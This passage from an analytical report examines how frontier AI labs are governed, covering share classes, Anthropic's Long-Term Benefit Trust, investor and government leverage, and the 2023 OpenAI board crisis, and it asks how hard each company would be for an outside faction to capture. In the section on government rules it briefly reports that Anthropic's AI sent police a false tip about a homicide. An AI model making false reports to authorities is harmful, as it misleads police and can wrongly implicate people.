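Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic while building competing models. According to Anthropic's filing, "primarily strategic business partners" hold its non-voting Class N shares, although in most industries stakes as large as Amazon's and Google's would come with influence over the board.

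If a partner sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally convert into Class A shares with one vote each. A captor could in principle accumulate votes this way that the partner never had, but the founders' 50.1% would still decide every general shareholder vote. A partner could more realistically use its stake to pressure the company by threatening to sell quickly, which would depress the share price, or to withhold money from the next funding round. Either threat would carry more weight if the partner also supplied the company's computers.

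Microsoft's position at OpenAI is similar. It held about 27% of the commercial company after the October 2025 restructuring, but the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors. Microsoft can try to influence decisions as a large shareholder and supplier, but it cannot dismiss anyone.

The US government could become a shareholder too. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman has suggested giving it 5% of OpenAI through a sovereign wealth fund, and that this would probably need approval from Congress. A 5% stake would give the government a financial interest in OpenAI's success, though not the power to choose its board. Because the government also has power over OpenAI's rivals, they could reasonably wonder whether it would treat them fairly.

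### Government customers and the industry's own rules

Several labs have also had the same government customers. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A customer can cancel orders or attach conditions to new ones, but these sums give the department little leverage over companies of this size. Each contract's maximum value is a little over 1% of what Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in a year.

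The government's power to make rules is a stronger tie, because one rule can bind every lab. VandeHei and Allen report that after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent police a false tip about a homicide, the White House told AI companies in general that they must report security incidents and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". The demand looks sensible, and a duty to report incidents could help expose a captured lab, but a single announcement prompted by one company's mistake put an obligation on the whole industry.

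The labs are trying to write rules for themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety standards and share information. Plans made in 2026 go further. VandeHei and Allen report that President Trump has approved a basic framework under which AI companies would regulate themselves and perhaps one another, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company are working on different versions. All of this is voluntary so far, so an industry body could only persuade its members.

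Such a body could make capture easier or harder, depending on its powers. If each company could inspect the others, a captured lab would find it harder to hide what it was doing. If a central committee could approve or forbid releases, whoever controlled it could block every company's releases at once. The companies might also come to trust the committee's judgement enough to follow it without checking, which would give the committee something close to the power to direct them. A body that can publish its findings but can't give orders would offer most of the benefit with less of this risk.

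Even a purely advisory body would bring the heads of the labs together regularly. That could help them warn one another about an attempted capture, but it would also let a government make the same demand of all of them at a single meeting.

### Chinese developers

Chinese labs are subject to a different government, so they are the most likely to make decisions that an American captor could not control. But they are hardly independent of one another, because the Chinese state can legally compel them all.

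China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Its Company Law requires firms to provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate inside them, and the Party's constitution calls for a branch in any workplace with at least three Party members. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules and pass a security assessment if their service could influence public opinion. These rules let officials block a product and demand cooperation in particular cases.

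They do not show that the Party runs these companies from day to day. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek began as private ventures, compete hard with one another and make their own technical choices. A Party branch in a private company may do little more than organise meetings, or it may influence the founder, and outsiders can seldom tell which. But a determined leadership in Beijing would not need to win over the founders one by one, so the Chinese labs together offer little more protection against capture by Beijing than a single lab would.

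An American faction trying to capture the labs, however, could threaten Anthropic, OpenAI and Google through the same laws, courts and agencies, but not Moonshot, which is Chinese. A Chinese lab therefore adds more protection against such a faction than another American lab would. Washington can't apply most of its usual pressure to Chinese labs, though its export controls do limit the chips they can buy.

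China has about a seventh as much recent AI computing power as the United States, and its best model is three months behind. That might be enough to stop an American faction from dominating the world, because the Chinese government would have a motive to resist and some of the means. It would help Americans much less if a faction controlled their government or companies. China would have little reason to restore American institutions, and the faction could use the Chinese threat to justify taking more power. Open weights are the only form of Chinese help that doesn't require trusting Beijing's intentions, because people elsewhere can run and modify the models themselves.

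### Rivalry among the labs

Many people would object that focusing on these ties overlooks how much the companies want to beat one another, and there is plenty of evidence that they do. The lead changes hands within weeks, and each company has a commercial reason to publicise another's misconduct. Their leaders do not seem to be friends either. Musk once called Anthropic "evil" (Garfinkle, 2026, *SpaceX’s IPO filing is full of surprises*).

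They also disagree about who should hold the wealth and power that AI creates. VandeHei and Allen compare three proposals from the autumn of 2026. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, Musk wants to give shares directly to the public, and Altman has suggested the government stake. An argument that persuaded one of the three to cooperate with a faction might well repel the other two. Rivalry therefore protects well against a secret agreement among the labs and against capture that spreads by persuasion from one chief executive to another.

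Rivalry between the labs protects less well against outside pressure. A threat to withhold chips or licences works on each company separately, whether or not their leaders get along. Competition may even make such pressure more effective. If a government offers favourable treatment to whichever lab cooperates first, each chief executive has to consider that a rival may accept and that refusing could mean falling behind permanently. The companies could agree to refuse together, but that is harder when each expects the others to undercut it.

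Developers will also do business with rivals they dislike if the price is good enough. SpaceX sold computing power to Anthropic despite Musk's dislike of the company, and Anthropic was willing to depend on a competitor to get it.

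## Who can remove the head of the company: SpaceX, Meta, Alphabet and Anthropic

Outside pressure on a chief executive does less damage if someone else at the company can dismiss them for giving in. The second premise of the case against relying on several labs is that nobody can readily do so. This is true of SpaceX and Meta and partly true of Alphabet. It is false under Anthropic's formal rules, even though the founders have more votes than all the other shareholders combined.

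### One person with most of the votes

SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class A shares, which the public can buy and which carry one vote each, and Class B shares, which carry ten. Musk is chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman. Press reports put his share of the votes at 85.1% before the listing and 82.4% after it, and Digital Journal's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) also gives a figure above 82%. The sale raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, but reduced Musk's share of the votes by less than three percentage points.

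A majority of the votes would be enough for Musk to choose the board, but SpaceX's rules protect him in two further ways. First, Class B shareholders separately elect most of the directors, so Musk keeps a majority of the board for as long as he holds most of the Class B votes, even if his share of all votes falls below half. For example, if a company has ten Class B shares with ten votes each and 90 other shares with one vote each, someone with six Class B shares has 60 of the 190 votes, less than a third, but still chooses most of the directors.

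Musk is also protected because only a vote of the Class B shareholders, which he controls, can remove him from his posts. An ordinary Delaware board can at least dismiss a controlling shareholder as chief executive and force a public fight over the directors' seats. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and its directors cannot begin that process. If a faction won Musk over, directors could still object, resign or go to the press, but they could not take away his authority to give orders.

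Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman, and in recent years he has held about 61% of its votes, also through shares that carry ten votes each. The board could dismiss him, but he could then replace the board, which is the more ordinary kind of founder control. In 2019 outside shareholders cast about two thirds of their votes for a proposal to appoint an independent chair, but it failed because Zuckerberg opposed it.

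Meta could weaken Zuckerberg's control by issuing more one-vote shares, but only by issuing a great many. If he has 61 of every 100 votes, the company must add 22 new votes for every existing 100 before he drops to half, because 61/122 = 0.5. In October 2026, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* carried a headline about Meta considering a record $95 billion share sale. At close to Meta's recent share price, that sale would still leave him with well over half the votes.

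Zuckerberg's death would not necessarily end the concentration of votes either. Meta has told investors that control of his shares would then pass to people or entities he has chosen. Someone who wanted to capture Meta's leadership and was willing to wait might find one of them easier to win over than Zuckerberg.

### Two founders above the chief executive

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes as of 2025, though neither held a majority alone. They gave up their executive posts in 2019 but stayed on the board. Sundar Pichai runs the company, and the head of Google DeepMind reports to him.

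A captor who won over only one of Alphabet's founders would still need the support of many other shareholders. If Page and Brin each have about 26% of the votes, everyone else has about 48%. With Brin opposed, Page would need about half of that 48% to change the board. A captor who won over both founders could install a new board and, through it, a new chief executive.

Pichai is the more obvious target for someone who wants quick results, because he can give orders today. Unlike Musk or Zuckerberg, though, he could be dismissed by people above him and could not reverse the decision. How much this helps depends on whether Page, Brin and the other directors would notice that something was wrong, and Page and Brin might not, because they do not run the company.

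After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's founders negotiated for years for a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought a single corporation should not control very powerful AI. The talks ended in 2021 without success. Independence would have created a second body that could refuse the demands of anyone who captured Alphabet, but it would also have weakened Alphabet's power to dismiss DeepMind's own leaders.

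No founder holds a majority of the votes at Microsoft or Amazon. Both companies have a single class of voting shares, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, has roughly a tenth of the votes or less. Each company has about a dozen directors, so around seven of them can dismiss the chief executive, and no single shareholder can reverse the decision.

The drawback of this arrangement is that outsiders can gain influence with fairly small stakes. In 2013 Microsoft offered a board seat to ValueAct, an investment fund that owned less than 1% of Microsoft's shares, a week after Steve Ballmer announced he would retire as chief executive. ValueAct wanted better returns, but a captor could use the same method if it won over enough other shareholders. It would have to persuade them openly, which is a considerable safeguard.

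### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Its structure separates ownership from control more than the other companies' structures do. The table is based on Anthropic's prospectus and Lichtenberg's account of it. "General votes" are votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of three of the seven directors.

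| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits and value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, and never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC (a single share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
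| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders' voting majority at Anthropic is new. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported before the listing that its leaders had never had extra votes. The company asked shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

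The Class F share lets the founders keep control with almost no stake in the company. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. That implies a total of about 17 billion shares, so each founder owns about 1.4% and the seven together own about 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2% of the company. The rules would let them give away 98% of their holdings, leaving about 0.2% of the company, and still control 50.1% of general votes. A founder with ordinary ten-vote shares needs more than 9% of a company to control it, and issuing new shares can dilute that founder's votes but not the Class F votes.

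This could make the founders harder to pressure, since a threat to Anthropic's share price matters less to people who have given most of their shares away. For the same reason, they would lose little if one of their decisions ruined the other shareholders.

### How Anthropic's board could dismiss Amodei

Anthropic created the Trust because it thought its status as a public benefit corporation was not enough. That status lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable to anyone except shareholders, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

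The Trust was initially to elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and eventually three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). It now elects four of seven.

Four of Anthropic's seven directors are enough to dismiss Dario Amodei. The founders could not then vote those four out, because Class F shares do not count in elections for the Trust's seats. Even with the support of all six of his co-founders, Amodei could not keep his job by outvoting the other shareholders, as Musk and Zuckerberg can.

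In early October, the Trust had only three directors on the board because one of its seats was empty. To dismiss Amodei, those directors would have needed a fourth vote, either from Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred shareholders had elected, or from one of the Amodeis. The Trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat, but according to loops, it had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

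Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister and the company's president, chairs the board. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic counts as a controlled company because of the Trust's power over the board, and it uses the resulting exemption to put her on the nominating and governance committee. The Trust's power over the board was meant to restrain management, but it has freed the company from a rule that would have kept a senior executive off that committee. In October, the members of the separate safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both of whom hold Trust seats.

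Trustees are entitled to advance notice of certain important actions. In loops' account of the rules before the listing, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. Notice could give the Trust's directors time to stop a sale to a captor. It would help less if a captured chief executive used a model inside the company, since nothing would be transferred, or if the executive failed to give notice.

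A captor who had won over Amodei could keep him in office without controlling the whole board. If all seven seats were filled, he would be safe as long as the three directors outside the Trust's seats and one of the Trust's four declined to dismiss him. The trustees could replace that fourth director if enough of them agreed. Four of the five trustee seats were filled in late October, so if a decision takes three votes, two reluctant trustees could block it. Honest directors and trustees could protect Amodei in this way simply because they believed his account of what was going on.

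### What happens when the founders disagree or leave

All seven founders had jobs at Anthropic when it listed. Besides the Amodeis, Scripps News lists Tom Brown as chief compute officer, Jack Clark as head of public benefit, Jared Kaplan as chief science officer, Sam McCandlish as chief architect and Chris Olah as head of interpretability research. Six of the seven people who control the Class F vote therefore work under Dario Amodei, the chief executive. They are well placed to notice odd behaviour by him, but perhaps slower to vote against him than outsiders would be. If founders who lost their jobs also had to leave Founder LLC, the chief executive would have some power over who votes there.

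If the founders deadlock, the other shareholders decide, because the Class F votes then split in the same proportions as the public's votes.

The number of founders a captor needs falls as founders leave. Popular AI describes the rule as a majority of the continuing founders, which gives these figures:

| Founders remaining in the LLC | Needed to control its vote |
| --- | --- |
| 7 or 6 | 4 |
| 5 or 4 | 3 |
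| 3 | 2 |

According to Lichtenberg, Class F disappears only when fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days. Two people could therefore end up directing 50.1% of general votes at one of the world's most valuable companies. Ordinary departures could lead to this, since the seven founders are unlikely to all stay indefinitely.

KSL reports that once Class F is gone, the board divides into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. One group would presumably be up for election each year. Companies stagger terms this way to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace the whole board at one meeting. At Anthropic, a buyer would face a larger obstacle because the Trust would still choose four of the seven directors, and Class T has no expiry date. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave.

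Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone who does not share its mission acquires the Class T share. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. But outsiders cannot easily enforce that duty, and a hostile Class T holder could choose the directors who interpret it.

### Whether founders and employees can overrule the Trust

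If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, the people it supervises could rewrite its role, so it has less power than its four seats appear to give it.

The prospectus cover is consistent with his reading but does not prove it. It describes Class E, the employees' stock, as voting only on "certain limited matters", without listing them. Popular AI describes these as votes on specified protections. It would make sense for those protections to cover the Trust's own powers, because Class F alone would otherwise let the founders dominate any general vote to change the company's charter.

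When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it described failsafe provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. In October 2026, loops found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the agreement governing the Trust, which was not public. So shareholders can probably overrule the trustees, but after the listing they would probably need support from both founders and employees.

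A power to cancel one of the Trust's decisions within a day would let Amodei's colleagues undo his dismissal. A power to abolish the Trust after months of notice is less dangerous, because the Trust's directors would have time to replace him and explain why.

Requiring an employee vote would make it hard to remove the Trust in secret, since thousands of people would have to be asked to vote, but it would not guarantee that they defended the Trust. OpenAI's employees rallied behind Altman after its board dismissed him in 2023, and Anthropic's might do the same for Amodei if they trusted him more than the four outside trustees.

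### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The post also raises concerns about investors' power over the Trust.

The trustees in late October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke joined in June and Stubbs in October. Shah is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. The founders' direct influence on the Trust has therefore faded, although the trustees they chose helped choose later ones.

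Letting trustees elect one another keeps management from packing the Trust, at least formally, but it would also let a captured majority of trustees do so. If three of the five seats are enough to elect trustees, three captured trustees could replace the other two when their one-year terms ended. The resulting Trust would have no dissenters and could choose four directors. This would take longer than bribing a chief executive, and longer, staggered terms would slow it further.

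Labs also trust only a small pool of people to oversee them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of Anthropic's first five trustees, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, as Stokel-Walker reports. His experience probably makes him better at the job. But if several labs keep choosing overseers from the same pool, an argument that persuades the overseers of one lab is more likely to persuade those of another.

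It is hard to tell how the current trustees would act under pressure. The law scholar Kevin Frazier called choosing five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which fits the trustees' careers in health, security, economics and physics. That gap may not matter much for recognising a captured chief executive, because someone who has run a central bank or advised a senator probably knows more about political pressure than most machine learning researchers do. But to judge whether an unusual order for a model is dangerous, the trustees would need technical advice from people who do not report to Amodei.

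### The smallest controlling groups

The table below shows the smallest group that can control each company, counting only formal powers. We assume that Anthropic's trustees decide by simple majority and that founders and employees do not overrule them.

| Company | Smallest controlling group | Number of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX | Musk | 1 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | 1 |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin | 2 |
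| Anthropic | A majority of the trustees, acting through the directors they choose | 3 |
| OpenAI | A majority of the OpenAI Foundation's directors | About 5 |
| Microsoft, Amazon | A majority of the board, unless shareholders replace it | About 7 |

Anthropic is the hardest of the four to classify because control is split between two groups. Three trustees can choose the directors who choose the chief executive, but trustees have no authority over daily management. Four founders can win any general shareholder vote, but they can't stop the directors chosen by the Trust from dismissing Amodei. Someone who wanted both powers would have to capture at least seven people, because trustees can't have a financial stake in the company, which rules out the founders.

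SpaceX and Meta each have one person in legal control, but neither company is among the three leading labs, which are Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone who wanted the strongest formal hold on those three would have to capture about ten people, compared with two for SpaceX and Meta. This weakens the second premise at the companies with the best models, where it matters most.

However, a captor might manage without formal control by winning over the three chief executives, if the people above them failed to notice or hesitated to act. The legal structure of the leading labs limits how long a captured chief executive can last after discovery, but it does much less to help anyone discover the capture.

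### One person compared with a group

Dividing control among several people protects a company mainly because a captor has to keep the approach secret. As an invented example, suppose each person a captor approaches has a 50% chance of agreeing, and anyone who refuses tells the others, which ends the attempt. The captor then has a 50% chance of winning over a single controlling founder, a 25% chance (0.5²) of winning over two people, and about a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of winning over four.

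Founders who refuse may keep quiet out of fear or loyalty. If only half of them tell anyone, a captor who needs four of seven founders can sometimes continue after a refusal, and the chance of success rises to about 18%, still much lower than with one founder.

The calculation assumes that each person decides independently, which may overstate how hard it is to capture founders as close as Anthropic's. The founders also have unequal influence. If the other six usually follow Dario Amodei, a captor who has won him over may need to do little more. Page and Brin have also worked closely together for a long time, although neither works for the other.

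Control by a single founder protects a company in one way, because nobody can outvote a founder who refuses. If Zuckerberg turned a faction down, it could not get control of Meta by winning over his colleagues, whereas a majority of Anthropic's trustees could give way even if the rest refused. Concentrated control therefore depends on one person's character, and it works well if that person is unusually hard to bribe, frighten or persuade, and very badly otherwise.

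### Founder control as a weakness and as a shield

The usual complaint about founder control is that it makes managers hard to remove, and this applies equally to a founder whom someone else has captured. At SpaceX, the directors, the other shareholders and a would-be buyer all lack the votes to replace Musk. He could lose his independence without doing anything illegal. If he came to share a faction's aims, or feared what it could do to his other companies, he could run SpaceX to serve those aims, and nobody inside the company could overrule him.

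Defenders of founder control reply that if shareholders had the final say, a captor would only have to win over shareholders instead of founders. The Information reports that Anthropic's founders wanted extra votes to help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure. A fund that cares only about next year's profits might push for a risky release, and a hostile buyer might want the models for purposes the founders reject. KSL notes that Anthropic has long worried about AI falling into authoritarian or otherwise dangerous hands.

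Investors seem willing to accept the arrangement. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, dual-class technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of promising companies can more easily insist on control, so the comparison does not show that founder control caused the better returns. It also measures only shareholders' returns, and a captured AI lab would mostly harm other people.

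Class F helps protect Anthropic from a takeover, but less than "50.1% of the votes" implies, because the Trust was already the main barrier before the founders received their extra votes. Without Class F, a hostile buyer would need most of the Class A shares. At the listing price that could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which few buyers other than governments and the largest companies could pay. Even then, the buyer could elect only three directors, because the Trust would still choose four. Class F does protect those three seats, which matter when a Trust seat is vacant, and it stops impatient shareholders from passing resolutions.

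Meta has no comparable trust, so the defenders' case is stronger there. If Zuckerberg gave up his extra votes, a group of large funds could choose the whole board. The funds might be a useful check on him, or a government might find a few fund managers easier to pressure than one stubborn founder. Anthropic gives different bodies the power to choose different directors, which avoids relying entirely on either fund managers or a founder.

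Executives do not need a founder majority to resist pressure. Anthropic held to its limits on military use in its dispute with the Pentagon before its founders had any extra votes. Its investors at the time were private and had chosen to back a company with an unusual mission, and public shareholders may be less patient. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes the new pressure for profits as a test of that mission and reports that the filing gives the company leeway.

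Independent oversight has critics too. Fortune describes a paper arguing that the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman put investors at risk and undermined the mission they were meant to protect, since he stayed and they left. One could conclude that boards should not have such powers, or that OpenAI's board had too little support to use them. Either way, four Anthropic directors who wanted to dismiss Amodei would have to consider how his employees, investors and co-founders might react.

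## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 and the structure since

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, they badly misjudged how staff and investors would react, and within four days they agreed to take him back. No other frontier lab's board is known to have dismissed its chief executive.

On paper, these directors had far more power over Altman than Meta's or SpaceX's directors have over their founders. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and restructured in 2019 to raise capital, but the non-profit's board still governed the whole organisation. A non-profit has no owners, so no shareholder could vote the directors out. Altman had no controlling shares. In 2026 he admitted to an indirect stake through the start-up incubator Y Combinator, according to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*, but it gave him no say over who sat on the board.

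The board had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three held no equity in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University. Four votes made a majority, so the three outsiders needed Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman.

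Sutskever described his part in Altman's dismissal under oath in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but thought it unfeasible until several directors left and most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The three independent directors asked him for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of consistently lying and setting executives against one another. He sent it only to them, in a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard about them.

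The outside directors had their own complaints. Toner testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). McCauley said they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The board had full authority over Altman but relied on him for much of what it knew about the company.

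### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday 17 November, the board announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The announcement (OpenAI, 2023) gave no examples. The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and predicted "a seamless transition". Brockman was removed as chairman and was supposed to keep his job, but he quit that afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reports that three more people, including the director of research, had left by evening.

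Over the weekend, McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and describing "an evil coup". Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalls Toner replying that this could be consistent with the mission, but he disagreed.

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplier of computing. The American Bazaar reported that within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had prepared for a collapse by finishing the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues. Talks about Altman's return failed on Sunday. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, and Microsoft promised jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them.

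On Monday employees published a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. It had 505 signatures at first, including Murati's and Sutskever's, according to Tech Monitor (2023). By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to people with direct knowledge of the letter. The Financial Times interviewed them for *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, carried by The Irish Times (2023).

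Among investors, Thrive Capital led efforts to bring Altman back. On Shear's first day, Vinod Khosla, another early backer, called on him to quit. Some venture capital firms explored legal action against the board.

On Tuesday 21 November, the board gave in and gave Altman and Brockman their jobs back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

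The directors never lost their legal power. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three were still a majority of the four-person board. They could have kept Shear as CEO, but OpenAI would have lost almost all its employees.

### Why legal power was not enough

Many employees owned equity, and Thrive was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion. If the company collapsed, the sale would probably fall through and the shares could become nearly worthless. Employees had other reasons to sign, including loyalty to Altman and anger at how the board had treated him.

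Signing became safer as more people signed. An employee who doubted Altman but stayed while 500 colleagues left would have owned part of a company that could no longer do its work. Once most of the staff had signed, it made sense for the rest to sign too, whatever they thought of him. The 97% signing rate is therefore weak evidence of how many employees trusted Altman.

Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave credible. Hundreds of researchers could not easily have found jobs together at a start-up, and they needed enormous amounts of computing power to continue working. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computers and could pay everyone. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had offered up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others over. That comes to about $38 million for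 each of the 770 employees if all had gone.

Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk, according to Courthouse News. He did not need to demand Altman's return, because Microsoft's job offers made it much easier for OpenAI's staff to do so.

The directors also explained little about their decision. They said Altman was "not consistently candid", which could mean a serious deception or a few awkward omissions. Nadella said he could not get clear answers from them either, and called the affair "amateur city". Meanwhile, Altman and Brockman could tell employees their side. A board that wants staff to accept a dismissal probably has to give its reasons in the first few hours, before people publicly commit to the other side.

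### Weak boards, a badly handled dismissal, or a popular chief executive

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares the structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that all three end up resolving tensions in favour of financial interest. The OpenAI crisis fits this view, since the directors held no equity and had a legal duty to the mission, and they lost to people with money at stake. But a single case does not establish that oversight boards cannot withstand financial pressure, as some people conclude. Boards of other large companies regularly dismiss chief executives who do not return.

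Sutskever's testimony is more direct evidence that the board handled the dismissal badly. He said the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced. Most of his screenshots came from Murati, and he relied on her account of several incidents without checking it with the people involved. His memo suggested that the board talk to certain employees, but he did not know whether anyone had. He had not expected the staff to "feel strongly either way".

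The board also made Murati interim chief executive without securing her support. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, yet within three days she signed the letter demanding that the directors resign. A candidate willing to explain and defend the decision might have kept more of the staff.

OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the board had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not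 mandate removal".

That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even when it doesn't have to. The committee that hired WilmerHale consisted of directors who had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI released only a summary of the firm's review. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. Toner and McCauley were less satisfied, and said in a joint statement that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (quoted in Techlife News, *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, 2024).

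Trust and safety are also harder to separate than the summary implies. Part of Sutskever's memo accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review. Sutskever later conceded that he had known this only second-hand, and he did not know whether the review took place. Such an accusation would worry a board even if the model was not dangerous, because a board cannot judge safety if it cannot rely on what executives tell it.

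Altman's supporters would say the staff were right and the board was wrong. He testified that he is "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", and the new board endorsed him unanimously. OpenAI's valuation has risen about tenfold since the crisis, so employees who wanted him back for financial reasons judged well. But two of the signatories who knew him best had serious complaints about him. Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". Their signatures show that they preferred Altman's return to the likely alternative.

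The board probably lost so quickly because it handled the dismissal badly, but more careful preparation would have been risky too. If the directors had consulted investors, interviewed more employees and lined up a committed successor, Altman would very likely have found out, and Sutskever thought Altman would then have stopped them. A surprise dismissal reduces that risk but leaves the staff unprepared. Employees' equity and Microsoft's offer would also have mattered however well the directors explained themselves. The case therefore supports the practical half of premise 2, that nobody can readily remove the people who direct a lab, although one failed attempt cannot show that every attempt would fail.

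### What the crisis suggests about capture

Directors who suspected a chief executive of serving an outside faction could easily find themselves in the same position as OpenAI's board, although nobody in the episode accused Altman of this. Their evidence would probably consist of small incidents, much of it second-hand. They would want to keep their inquiry secret from the chief executive, who controlled their information. The chief executive would deny everything and might tell the staff within hours that the board was attempting a coup.

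The staff might react differently if they saw good evidence that their chief executive was working for a foreign government, for instance, because many people who would forgive a lack of candour would not forgive that. The directors would have to publish the evidence, though, and lawyers might advise against it.

Control of OpenAI in 2023 extended well beyond the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman. Employees, investors and Microsoft together could reverse the dismissal, although no shareholder had the right to do so. These groups all supported Altman, so a captor who had secretly won him over would have had their support too, without having to persuade them separately, for as long as they believed he was still acting for OpenAI. If they had found out, they could have turned against him, and he could not have kept the company running without them.

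As Microsoft's offer suggests, a rich enough buyer could also capture a lab by hiring most of its staff and leaving the legal entity behind, without a shareholder vote or board approval. The $29 billion that Nadella mentioned was about a third of OpenAI's valuation at the time. Few organisations could do this, since they would need spare computing capacity and staff willing to move, and they would not automatically get the existing models. But rules about selling shares or appointing directors do not protect against it.

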